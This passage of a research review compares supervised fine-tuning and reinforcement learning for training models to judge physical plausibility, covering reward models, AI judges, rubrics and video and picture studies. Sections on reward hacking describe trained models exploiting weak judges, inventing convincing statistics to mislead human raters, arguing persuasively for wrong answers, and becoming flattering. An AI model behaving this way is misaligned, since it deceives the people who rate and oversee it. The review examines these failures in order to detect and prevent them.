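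In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that common methods treat a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 vote. They estimate each rater's reliability and give contested pairs less weight in preference tuning, though their formula still gives an evenly split pair a weight of one half. The method assumes that there is a true preference for the votes to reveal. A rater who often thinks of carpeted stairs when others think of stone ones would look unreliable, so keeping all the votes is safer for plausibility.

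### AI judges and rubrics

An AI judge is an existing language model with instructions to score or compare replies. It needs no training data, it can give reasons, and a developer can change its criteria by editing the instructions. But its plausibility judgements may differ from the panel's, as GPT-4o's did on the word "cue".

Developers can also train a judge on human comparisons. In Feng and colleagues' version, the judge writes reasoning about each reply and then answers the question "Is this response good?" The probability of "Yes" is the reply's score. If two replies score 0.6 and 0.2, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Many other projects give the judge a reward of 1 whenever it picks the reply that people preferred. Feng and colleagues found that training with this reward was often unstable and frequently gave worse results than a plain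 Bradley–Terry model.

A rubric is a checklist that a judge scores item by item. The usual reward is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. Here is an invented rubric for endings to Mia's story, applied to two replies:

| Criterion | Weight | "The screen cracked." | "The stairs were so springy that they threw the phone back into Mia's hand." |
|---|---|---|---|
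| The outcome could happen | 4 | Yes | No |
| The reply says what became of the phone | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The reply gives a cause | 3 | No | Yes |
| The reply mentions the stairs | 1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Rubrics show exactly what earns reward, and a judge can usually answer four narrow questions more consistently than one broad one. Their main weakness, which the table also shows and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) analyses, is that a reply can make up for missing the critical item by satisfying easy ones. One alternative is to give credit for a group of items only if all of them hold. If the other three items counted only for endings that could happen, the springy stairs would earn nothing. But the judge would still have to decide whether the ending could happen, which is the plausibility question itself.

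### A reward model for stories

Stories have no correct answer, so they are a closer match to plausibility than mathematics is. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba used more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. A professional screenwriter had chosen the better continuation in each pair but given no reasons. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each pair in both orders and explain its choice. On about 1,400 pairs, it gave the same verdict both times and agreed with the screenwriter. They used its explanations for these pairs as demonstrations for SFT. They used the remaining pairs for GRPO, along with extra pairs on which several language models agreed. The table shows how often each judge agreed with screenwriters on 500 new pairs.

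| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model, 32 billion parameters | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.0% |
| Li and colleagues' judge, same size, after SFT | 63.1% |
| The same judge after RL | 68.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the Bradley–Terry model had learned very little and was a weak baseline. Feng and colleagues had better results with such models, which suggests that the gap would be smaller elsewhere. It is also unclear how much of the success comes from human data, because the main text describes a mixture of human and machine labels, but an appendix attributes the preference data to machine annotations.

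Li and colleagues then used the judge as the reward for a 72-billion-parameter story-writing model. People preferred its stories to Gemini's on 59.1% of 300 prompts and preferred Gemini's on 25.4%. They also preferred its stories 62.7% of the time to those of a model trained the same way but with the Bradley–Terry reward. A judge can therefore improve a model even if it disagrees with experts on almost a third of pairs. But these people judged whole stories, and a story can win with an exciting but implausible plot.

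### When two judges disagree

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether using two judges reduces the mistakes of each on medical and scientific questions. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model five separate times, with the same rubrics but a different judge each time. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by doctors, the trained models scored from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the best and worst judges was thus about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. They then combined judges in pairs.

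| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same average, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same weighting, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

If the Gemini and DeepSeek ratings of a reply differed by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale, the reply was dropped by giving it the average reward of the rest of its group, so it had no effect on training. This happened to about 5% of replies.

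The benefit is less certain than it appears in the table. On a science test with five training runs per method, the best pair of judges scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, not a significant difference. The health results also varied erratically with the threshold. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with no replies dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. Chance differences between training runs probably explain part of this pattern, since there is no obvious reason why dropping 2% of replies would do so much harm.

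Confidence weighting can give an accurate judge less weight than an inaccurate one when people's plausibility ratings vary widely. A judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance), where the variance is that of its predicted distribution over the five ratings. Suppose people would rate an ending exactly as they rated Mia's story. A judge that predicted this perfectly would give an average of 2.5 with a variance of 2.45, so its weight would be 0.29. A judge that was certain the rating would be 1 would have a weight of 1 and would pull the combined rating down to 1.3.

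Two judges are likely to disagree most about contested stories, so dropping disagreements also risks losing those stories. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the filter could discard a reply in which only one judge has noticed a safety problem. For plausibility, it makes more sense to send replies on which the judges disagree to human raters.

### Reward models that predict a spread

A reward model can also predict the whole spread of ratings. The simplest kind predicts a mean and a variance and assumes a bell curve, which fits Mia's ratings badly because they pile up at 1 and again at 5. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, assume no particular shape. Their model starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a reward, as image generators turn noise into pictures. Repeating this many times gives a range of rewards for the same reply. They report that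 these rewards form more separate peaks when human raters disagree more.

For a five-point scale, a simpler model that predicts one probability per rating is enough, and a developer can train it with the Brier score. Deciding how to use the spread of predicted ratings is harder. Wang, He and colleagues test a cautious reward that favours replies with a high lower bound over those with a high average. This is sensible when the spread reflects the reward model's uncertainty, but when it reflects real disagreement between people, it would teach the language model to avoid any ending that people see differently.

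### How reward rises while quality falls

All these scorers make mistakes, and RL makes high-scoring replies more likely, including those scored highly by mistake. Reward hacking is gaining reward in ways the reward's designers did not want. When it goes far enough, the reward keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement at OpenAI. Constant human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then ran RL against the smaller models and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell. The gain in gold score fitted the formula

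gain = *d* (α − β ln *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to each setup. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ln *d* = α/β − 1, and the gain is back to zero at ln *d* = α/β. The KL divergence at which all the benefit has gone is therefore e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 7.4 nats and returns to its starting level at 55.

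Ordinary noise cannot produce this fall in true quality. If the reward is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in reward is a real gain in quality, so true quality still rises with the reward. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as replies become less like those the reward model was trained on.

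Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance, so small plausibility projects may collect too few ratings to train a useful reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the number of comparisons. A developer therefore can't use those experiments to calculate how many ratings a given amount of RL requires.

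Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes it in methods such as DPO, which train directly on preferences. The study measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, so, like the 2022 study, it used one model to check another.

Mathematics problems can have known answers, so a judge's verdicts can be checked against them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement. Accuracy peaked early and then declined while the reward kept rising, and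 the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less and less.

Rubrics can fail in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the rubric items that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. With the weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

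About a third of the wrongly credited items asked for several things, and the judge accepted a reply that gave only some of them. In another third, the judge credited something that the reply had never stated. In most of the rest, the reply was on roughly the right topic but missed the exact point. A judge of story endings could easily make the second mistake, for example by assuming a carpet that the reply never mentioned.

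Even an accurate judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After a model was given medical training with the strong judge, the three stronger models rated it above the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they rated the original higher on 78.4%. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Each setup had only one training run, but the difference between the results with and without the rubric is too large to be a minor fluctuation.

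### Whether training teaches models to mislead people

The raters themselves may be fooled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RL makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on human verdicts about such arguments or on general chat preferences. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests.

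Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers drew 250 questions for each task. The false positive rate in the table is how often people accepted a wrong output, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RL.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | False positive rate before RL | After RL |
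|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. Its programs were harder to read but often passed the evaluators' tests.

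Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the findings. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. This doesn't settle whether the claims hold in the other two setups, but the numbers in the table are no longer a sound estimate of how normal training affects human judgement.

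Rewards based on approval have also caused trouble outside experiments. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also cites research in which human raters tended to favour replies that matched a user's beliefs. A plausibility model could similarly learn to rate whatever the user suggests as believable.

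### Arguments that move plausibility ratings

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Rankel and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives more direct evidence about plausibility. The study used 100 questions from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, each with its official answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the plausibility of every answer. Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it, and five with both, for a total of 3,000 ratings. Seventeen language models rated the same material, and also the answers without arguments, for another 13,600 judgements.

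The table shows the average human ratings on the scale from 1 to 5. The ratings without arguments come from the team's earlier study.

| Argument shown | Social IQa: official answer | Wrong answer | Gap | CommonsenseQA: official answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
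| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of official answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers take an argument for a very likely answer to mean that the answer is at most plausible. In every row with an argument, people distinguished less sharply between official and wrong answers than without one.

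The shift caused by arguments in favour was not quite statistically significant for Social IQa as a whole (p = 0.069), probably because rises and falls partly cancelled out. The other shifts were significant. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier round, so differences between the two groups of raters may also have contributed to the shifts.

This matters when the reward is rated plausibility, because arguing well can raise the reward as much as being right. Suppose four replies give Mia's story the same unlikely ending, and one adds an argument that lifts its rating from 2.3 to 2.8. GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives that reply an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would give a reply that had earned the 2.8 with a more plausible ending. Finding a better ending may require a better understanding of phones and stairs, while a persuasive style works for every story.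 If the ratings follow the table, the model would learn to argue for its weak endings but not for its good ones.

AI judges would make this worse. Arguments for wrong answers raised OpenAI models' ratings of them by 0.88 on Social IQa and 1.03 on CommonsenseQA, about twice as much as they raised people's ratings. Other models' ratings rose almost as much. GPT-4o wrote the arguments without any training against these raters, whereas a model in RL would get thousands of chances to learn what persuades its judge.

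### Warning signs

The training reward can't be used to detect the problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, it peaked at or near the end of training, long after the stronger models' scores had peaked. Developers need a separate measure that doesn't influence training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family every 20 steps to track how much the training judge overrates the replies. A growing gap is a warning, but this comparison can miss weaknesses that both judges share, such as favouring replies that contain arguments.

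Length is easier to monitor. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of replies reaching the 4,000-character limit rose from 4% to 97%. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, it rose to 43%, and a length penalty cut it to 0.2% without lowering the score. A developer training a model for plausibility should also count how often replies contain reasons, invented details or appeals to what "most people" know.

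Endings that become vague are another bad sign. "Mia picked up her phone and went on with her day" is hard to call implausible because it leaves out whether the phone worked. A video generator can similarly avoid physical errors by not showing the event.

A developer can test whether such monitoring works by planting a known bias in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, so they can observe when a model starts to exploit the bias. Monitoring that misses a planted preference for long replies will probably miss subtler biases too.

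### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to collect new human ratings during training. A check with five ratings for each of 200 new endings needs 1,000 ratings, which would cost roughly $330 at the price Palta and colleagues paid (about $1,000 for 3,000 ratings). If the endings differ in quality by about a point and raters disagree as much as AmbiStory's do, the average rating has a standard error of about 0.08, so a fall of 0.3 between two checks would be large enough to detect.

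The new ratings can also go into the reward model's training data. Mahmoud and colleagues mention work arguing that fixed rubrics miss failures that emerge only as a model changes, and a fixed reward model should have the same problem. But new ratings don't help if the raters find the model's arguments persuasive, because they would then train the reward model to score those arguments higher.

For that reason, raters and judges should score the ending without seeing the model's argument for it. The best evidence for this is the top row of the table above, where people separated official from wrong answers most clearly. That evidence is only about rating, because Palta and colleagues did not train a model on such ratings. Hiding the argument is not always possible. Kenton and colleagues' judge never saw the model's private reasoning, yet the model still learned to exploit the judge through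 the visible solution. In a story, "The phone landed on thick carpet" is both part of the event and a reason to believe it, so raters should also consider whether the carpet fits the story.

Hidden truth checks don't depend on persuading anyone. A developer can mix in questions with only one possible answer, such as whether the piano is on Ali's left or right, and keep the answers out of the reward. Kenton and colleagues needed such answers to see that their judge was failing. But the checks don't cover contested stories, so a model could keep answering the piano question correctly while learning to persuade people that the stairs in a story are springy.

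Another option is to train a critic to argue against each reply before the judge decides. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, this raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critics needed a word limit, because without one they won almost every time by writing at length. The method looks riskier for plausibility, because a critic can always describe circumstances in which a likely event would not happen, whereas a wrong solution in mathematics contains an error the critic can point to. When Palta and colleagues showed people arguments for and against each answer, the ratings of official answers fell by 0.75 and 0.65 points, while those of wrong answers hardly changed.

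Developers who use rubrics can change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before RL begins, while *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some items at each step so the model doesn't keep training against the same list. Leaving items out can't penalise a fault that no item mentions, so a rubric for plausibility also needs items that subtract reward for invented facts and irrelevant reasons.

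A stronger KL penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so a stronger penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Early stopping takes fewer resources and, on that evidence, works just as well, but the developer has to know when to stop. Kenton and colleagues point out that the developer can't identify the peak without true answers or fresh ratings. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial substitute that needs no outside judge. They give the model the rubric and sample its replies, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those replies with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge while the model is learning what the rubric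 requires, and the convergence stalls or reverses when learning stops. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. The signal depends on how the model itself interprets the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

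## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each add in experiments

A reward that resists gaming is only worth building if RL improves on SFT. Three studies tested this for physical plausibility. RL helped a lot with screening product pictures, less consistently with questions about videos, and not at all with rating videos. All three studies trained models that read images or video, so they are only indirect evidence about short stories like Mia's.

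### Screening product pictures

Hu and colleagues report the clearest gain, using the partial-credit reward described earlier. Their model must choose the plausible pictures of a medicine package from a set of four, or say that all four are faulty. Faults include a package that has changed shape, a shadow that falls the wrong way, a box that floats or an invented detail. People labelled 1,044 items for training and 468 for testing.

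The main score accepts any correct subset of the good pictures, while the exact-match score requires the complete set. The table shows the results for InternVL3-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters.

| Training | Main score | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.72 | not given |
| GRPO without SFT | 28.42 | not given |
| SFT on answers without reasoning | 45.94 | not given |
| SFT on reasoning | 53.63 | 23.72 |
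| SFT on reasoning, then more SFT | 55.13 | not given |
| SFT on reasoning, then GRPO rewarding exact matches | 58.55 | 38.89 |
| SFT on reasoning, then GRPO with partial credit | 59.83 | 41.45 |
| The same, with hard cases repeated | 64.74 | 44.66 |

GRPO alone added less than five points. Hu and colleagues suspect that the untrained model followed instructions too poorly to earn useful rewards. SFT on reasoning added about 30 points.

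A larger model, Qwen-VL-Max, wrote the reasoning. Training on 1,044 demonstrations it wrote when it was given the human answer raised the score to 51.07. Training on 10,724 demonstrations for which it had to find the answer itself raised the score only to 34.83, probably because many of its answers were wrong, as Qwen-VL-Max scored only 38.25 on the test. Having a model justify a known answer therefore worked well here, where each item had a definite answer. The 53.63 in the table comes from training on both sets of demonstrations and on picture captions.

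More SFT on the human-labelled items, including extra copies of the hard ones, gained 1.5 points, or seven test items. RL from the same starting point gained between 4.9 and 11.1 points.

The main score understates the effect of RL. After SFT, the model gave a complete and correct answer to 111 of the 468 items, and a correct but incomplete answer to another 140. After GRPO with the exact-match reward, these numbers were 182 and 92, so most of the improvement came from completing answers. The model trained with partial credit gave 194 complete answers, even though partial credit should in theory make a model more cautious about adding pictures. The 12-item difference between the two rewards may be chance, but partial credit may also have helped because it can give different scores to replies that would all earn zero under an exact-match reward.

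The best result came from repeating hard cases. The SFT model had got 434 training items wrong, and Hu and colleagues added a second copy of each for the last two of five passes. Over five runs, this raised the average score from 59.87 to 64.87. Adding 434 random items instead raised it only to 60.81, so the choice of items mattered more than the amount of training. With plausibility ratings, a "hard" item would have to be one where the model's predictions poorly match the full distribution of raters' judgements.

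On eight processors, SFT on the 1,044 items took about half an hour, GRPO took 10.6 hours, and GRPO with repeated hard cases took 12.7 hours. RL took more than twenty times as long as SFT, but it nearly doubled the exact-match score without new human labels.

RL may not account for all of the gain, however. Hu and colleagues froze the model's image-processing part during SFT but trained it during GRPO. Some of the gain could come from better perception of shadows and edges, which SFT might also have achieved with that part unfrozen. The extra SFT was also much shorter than the RL run, so the comparison does not show what SFT could do with equal computing time.

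The benefit also varied between tasks. On RealWorldQA, which asks about real photographs, SFT raised the score from 61.52 to 62.57 and ordinary GRPO raised it to 62.83, about one test question more than SFT. On general-knowledge questions with several right answers, GRPO raised the score from 34.21 after SFT to 45.63, and GRPO with partial credit raised it to 61.45. Part of that last gain is probably due to the scoring method, which matches the partial-credit reward more closely.

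### Questions about videos

*Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos and is meant for uses such as robots and self-driving cars. NVIDIA first ran SFT on about 3.7 million annotations, many written by other models, and then ran GRPO on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions.

Free-form answers about physical common sense are hard to score automatically, so NVIDIA converted a sample of its SFT data into questions with one correct option. For example, an annotation that a robot's next step is to put a cucumber in a bag can become a question about the most likely next step, with other steps as the wrong options. NVIDIA's staff chose wrong options that were believable but clearly incorrect, removed ambiguous questions and balanced the positions of the correct answers. The software also shuffled the options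 during training. A program could then reward the model for choosing the correct option and for using the right format.

This conversion gives a reliable reward, but it excludes items that people disagree on. Mia's story would either fail the ambiguity check or end up with a single official answer.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | 47.4 | 54.3 | 56.2 |
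| Intuitive physics, average of three tasks | 42.1 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| A robot's next action | 38.0 | 58.8 | 73.5 |
| Driving | 36.0 | 55.6 | 67.0 |
| A person's next step in a task | 50.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| Difficult robot cases (RoboFail) | 57.6 | 60.0 | 62.0 |

The intuitive physics tasks were reassembling shuffled pictures, noticing when objects vanish and telling whether a video runs backwards. RL helped most with driving and with predicting a robot's next action. On physical common sense, the test closest to judging plausibility, RL added 1.9 points, or about 11 of 604 questions. The standard error of a score on that many questions is about 2 points, so the gain could be chance. The drop in the score for predicting a person's next step is even less informative, because that test had only 100 questions.

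NVIDIA did not compare RL with more SFT on the same questions, and this matters because the RL questions closely resembled the test. NVIDIA collected 5,737 questions for the common-sense test and selected 604. It used 5,133 human-annotated questions for RL, exactly the number left over, so these were almost certainly the rest of the same pool. The multiple-choice questions in the SFT data, by contrast, came from captions written by a model. RL may therefore have helped partly because it gave the model its first practice with questions like those in the test.

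NVIDIA's newer model has no RL stage. According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), the part of the model that answers questions goes through pre-training and then SFT. The SFT data now contains human plausibility judgements, including 13,500 answers of "yes", "no" or "unclear" to questions about generated videos, and 3,400 videos that people rated from 1 to 5 for following physical laws. Together they make up less than 1% of the 2.2 million SFT samples. This shows that a large developer now finds SFT a reasonable way to use graded plausibility ratings, but it is not evidence that RL had failed, because NVIDIA also changed the data and the underlying model.

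### A video judge that RL did not improve

In *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give a computer-generated video two scores from 1 to 5, one for how faithfully it shows what its caption describes and one for how physically plausible it is. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B and ran SFT on 3,600 videos. An AI annotator had labelled these videos by checking each one against a human-reviewed list of possible errors. People then checked every label in the test set of 2,433 videos.

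For the RL stage, Chen and colleagues gave each score the distance reward from the worked example for Mia's story, but measured the distance from the label instead of the raters' mean. They summed the rewards for the two scores, then added half a point for a valid format and half a point for correctly stating whether the video showed enough to judge its physics. They trained with GRPO for one pass over the data, with four replies per video and no KL penalty. The table shows the correlation between the judge's scores and the human-checked labels.

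| Judge | Faithfulness | Physical plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.463 | 0.023 |
| SFT, scores before explanation | 0.608 | 0.317 |
| The same, then GRPO without written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.314 |
| SFT, reasoning before scores | 0.547 | 0.199 |
| The same, then GRPO with written reasoning | 0.543 | 0.086 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced all of the improvement. Reinforcement learning with GRPO made almost no difference when the judge was trained without written reasoning. GRPO with written reasoning made the judge much worse at assessing plausibility and reduced its ability to tell passing videos from failing ones to chance.

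Chen and colleagues suggest that GRPO works mainly on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and helps less with tasks that depend on perception. That may be part of the reason, but RL helped on Hu and colleagues' task, which also depends on perception.

The way the reward interacts with the scoring method may also explain the result. Chen and colleagues score each video by averaging the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose the judge gives one video a 55% chance of deserving a 5 and a 45% chance of deserving a 1, and gives another video 95% and 5%. The videos score 3.2 and 4.8, a sensible ranking. Under the distance reward, however, answering 5 earns the highest expected reward for both videos. If RL trains the judge until it puts all its probability on 5 in both cases, both videos score 5.0 and the scores no longer rank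 them.

Plausibility labels in this dataset cluster at the ends of the scale. Among test videos that showed enough to judge, 53% were labelled 5 and 41% were labelled 1 or 2. Chen and colleagues also found that writing the explanation first leaves the judge nearly certain of one score, and they think this explains the lower correlations after SFT with reasoning. RL may have made this worse, but testing that would require a run with a proper scoring rule.

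Doubling the number of training videos from 1,800 to 3,600 raised the plausibility correlation from 0.247 to 0.317, whereas RL did not improve it. The new labels were cheap here because an AI annotator supplied them.

### Plausible videos in which nothing happens

The same study shows why a plausibility score should not be the only reward. The test videos came from ten generators, and 25.0% of them never showed the event in the caption. One caption describes a phone that slips off a balcony rail and falls into a swimming pool. In the video from CogVideoX1.5-5B, the phone stays on the rail for the full five seconds. Nothing in the video breaks the laws of physics, so a judge that checks only for physical errors would give it a high score.

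The share of such videos was 20.0% to 44.5% for the open-source generators, and 5.7% and 8.6% for the two proprietary ones. If Chen and colleagues had counted these videos as plausible, as earlier tests did, every open-source generator's average would have risen by 0.16 to 0.59 points. The generator that most often left out events would have moved ahead of two larger ones.

The generators may have failed to produce the events rather than learned to avoid them to earn a reward. But RL with a plausibility reward would reinforce leaving events out. Chen and colleagues' main measure therefore requires a video to score at least 4 for both faithfulness and plausibility. For the best generator, 44.2% of videos met this requirement. A story-writing model needs a similar rule, such as no reward for an ending that leaves out whether Mia's phone worked.

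### Does RL generalise better?

A well-known argument for RL is that models can apply what they learn from it to new situations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two methods on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and on a visual navigation task. Models trained with RL performed better when the rules or the images changed, while SFT models tended to memorise the rules they had trained on. But RL came after an initial round of SFT, which was still necessary to make the output format stable, so the result supports using RL after SFT rather than instead of it.

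*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalizes better but looks for the cause in the training data. It filters the SFT examples to narrow the gap, and it cites work in which small models reasoned better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after RL. GRPO also filters its data in effect, since groups of answers with equal rewards provide no learning signal. Part of RL's apparent advantage may therefore come from the selection of training examples.

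The plausibility studies offer little support for a general rule that SFT memorises. Chen and colleagues' SFT judge had a plausibility correlation of 0.35 on videos from the four generators in its training data and 0.29 on videos from six new ones. When they removed one of the five areas of physics from training, the correlation in that area fell by at most 0.09, and for acoustics it rose slightly. These changes are milder than new rules in a card game, but a plausibility model is more likely to face changes of this kind.

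RoboFail is the closest *Cosmos-Reason1* comes to testing generalisation, because NVIDIA used no RoboFail examples for training. SFT raised the score by 2.4 points and RL by another 2.0, but both gains are too small to distinguish from chance on 100 questions. RL's larger gains came on tests that resembled its training data. NVIDIA attributes the weak RoboFail result to a lack of similar training examples.

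### Does RL forget less?

Training on a narrow task can damage a model's other abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT and RL models that performed similarly on a new task, and found that the RL models kept much more of their earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task. They argue that RL tends towards the solution closest to the original model because it trains on the model's own replies, while SFT can move the model far from the original because its training answers come from another source.

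Suppose a model answers 2 to Mia's story 30% of the time and 3 only 10% of the time, and either answer would earn full reward. Of the models that always earn full reward, the one closest to the original answers 2 in 75% of cases and 3 in 25%, the same 3:1 ratio as before. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.92 nats. SFT on demonstrations where the answer is always 3 would also produce a model that earns full reward, but its divergence would be 2.30 nats.

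This advantage depends on having several equally good solutions. If the target for a story is the raters' exact distribution, only one set of probabilities for the five ratings is correct, so SFT and RL should produce the same probabilities. The trained models could still differ in their written reasoning and in their responses to other prompts.

None of the three plausibility studies reports how much general ability its models lost because of SFT or RL. A developer can measure this by running a few general tests before and after each stage. To protect the model's general abilities during SFT, *Cosmos 3* mixes one part of filtered pre-training data with four parts of new SFT data.

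### Why the results differ

The three projects differed in so many ways that no single cause stands out.

| | Product pictures | Questions about videos | Video judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from RL | 4.9 to 11.1 points | 1.9 points on common sense, 7.0 on intuitive physics | None |
| RL data | 1,044 items labelled by people | About 30,000 questions, mostly generated automatically | 3,600 videos labelled by AI |
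| Reward | Exact match or partial credit | Correct option | Distance from a score |
| Strength of KL penalty (β) | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0 |
| What the test measured | Correct choices | Correct choices | Correlation with scores |
| Comparison with more SFT | Yes | No | No |

The pattern fits the idea that RL helps when answers are clearly right or wrong and the test counts correct choices. It could also arise because Hu and colleagues trained the image-processing part of their model only during RL, while Chen and colleagues kept theirs frozen throughout. Separating these explanations would require running SFT and RL on the same data with the same parts of the model unfrozen.

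Noisy labels are another possible explanation, but probably a minor one. When people checked the AI annotator's scores for Chen and colleagues' test videos, they kept both scores for 88.1% of the videos and changed most of the rest by a single point. Hu and colleagues also made five passes over their training data, while Chen and colleagues made one. More passes might have improved the video judge, or they might have further increased its confidence in wrong scores.

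Written reasoning does not always make RL worse. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained text-only models to answer questions from supplied documents, cite them correctly and refuse when the answer was missing. GRPO raised the overall score by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 points for models that do not. One model without reasoning fell from 58.2 to 55.5 on one dataset. Reasoning probably helps more when the model can check its answer against a document than when the evidence is a brief movement in a video. Mia's story is an intermediate case, because a model can reason about stairs and phone cases, but the story does not mention a case or what the stairs are made of.

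### Whether the second stage is worth its cost

None of these studies used several people's ratings of the same item for training, so none directly tests the method for contested plausibility judgements. Their results still support starting with SFT, which is quick and produced most of the gains on the main scores. RL is most promising when human labels are expensive, the answers are definite, and the SFT model is often close to right, as it was when it gave incomplete answers in Hu and colleagues' study.

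The money for a GRPO run may be better spent on more ratings. Hu and colleagues' run used about 85 processor-hours, which would cost about $255 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. At the price Palta and colleagues paid, $255 would buy about 765 ratings, enough to rate each of 153 new stories five times. That would be a small addition to a dataset the size of AmbiStory, but it would expand a 300-story pilot project by about half.

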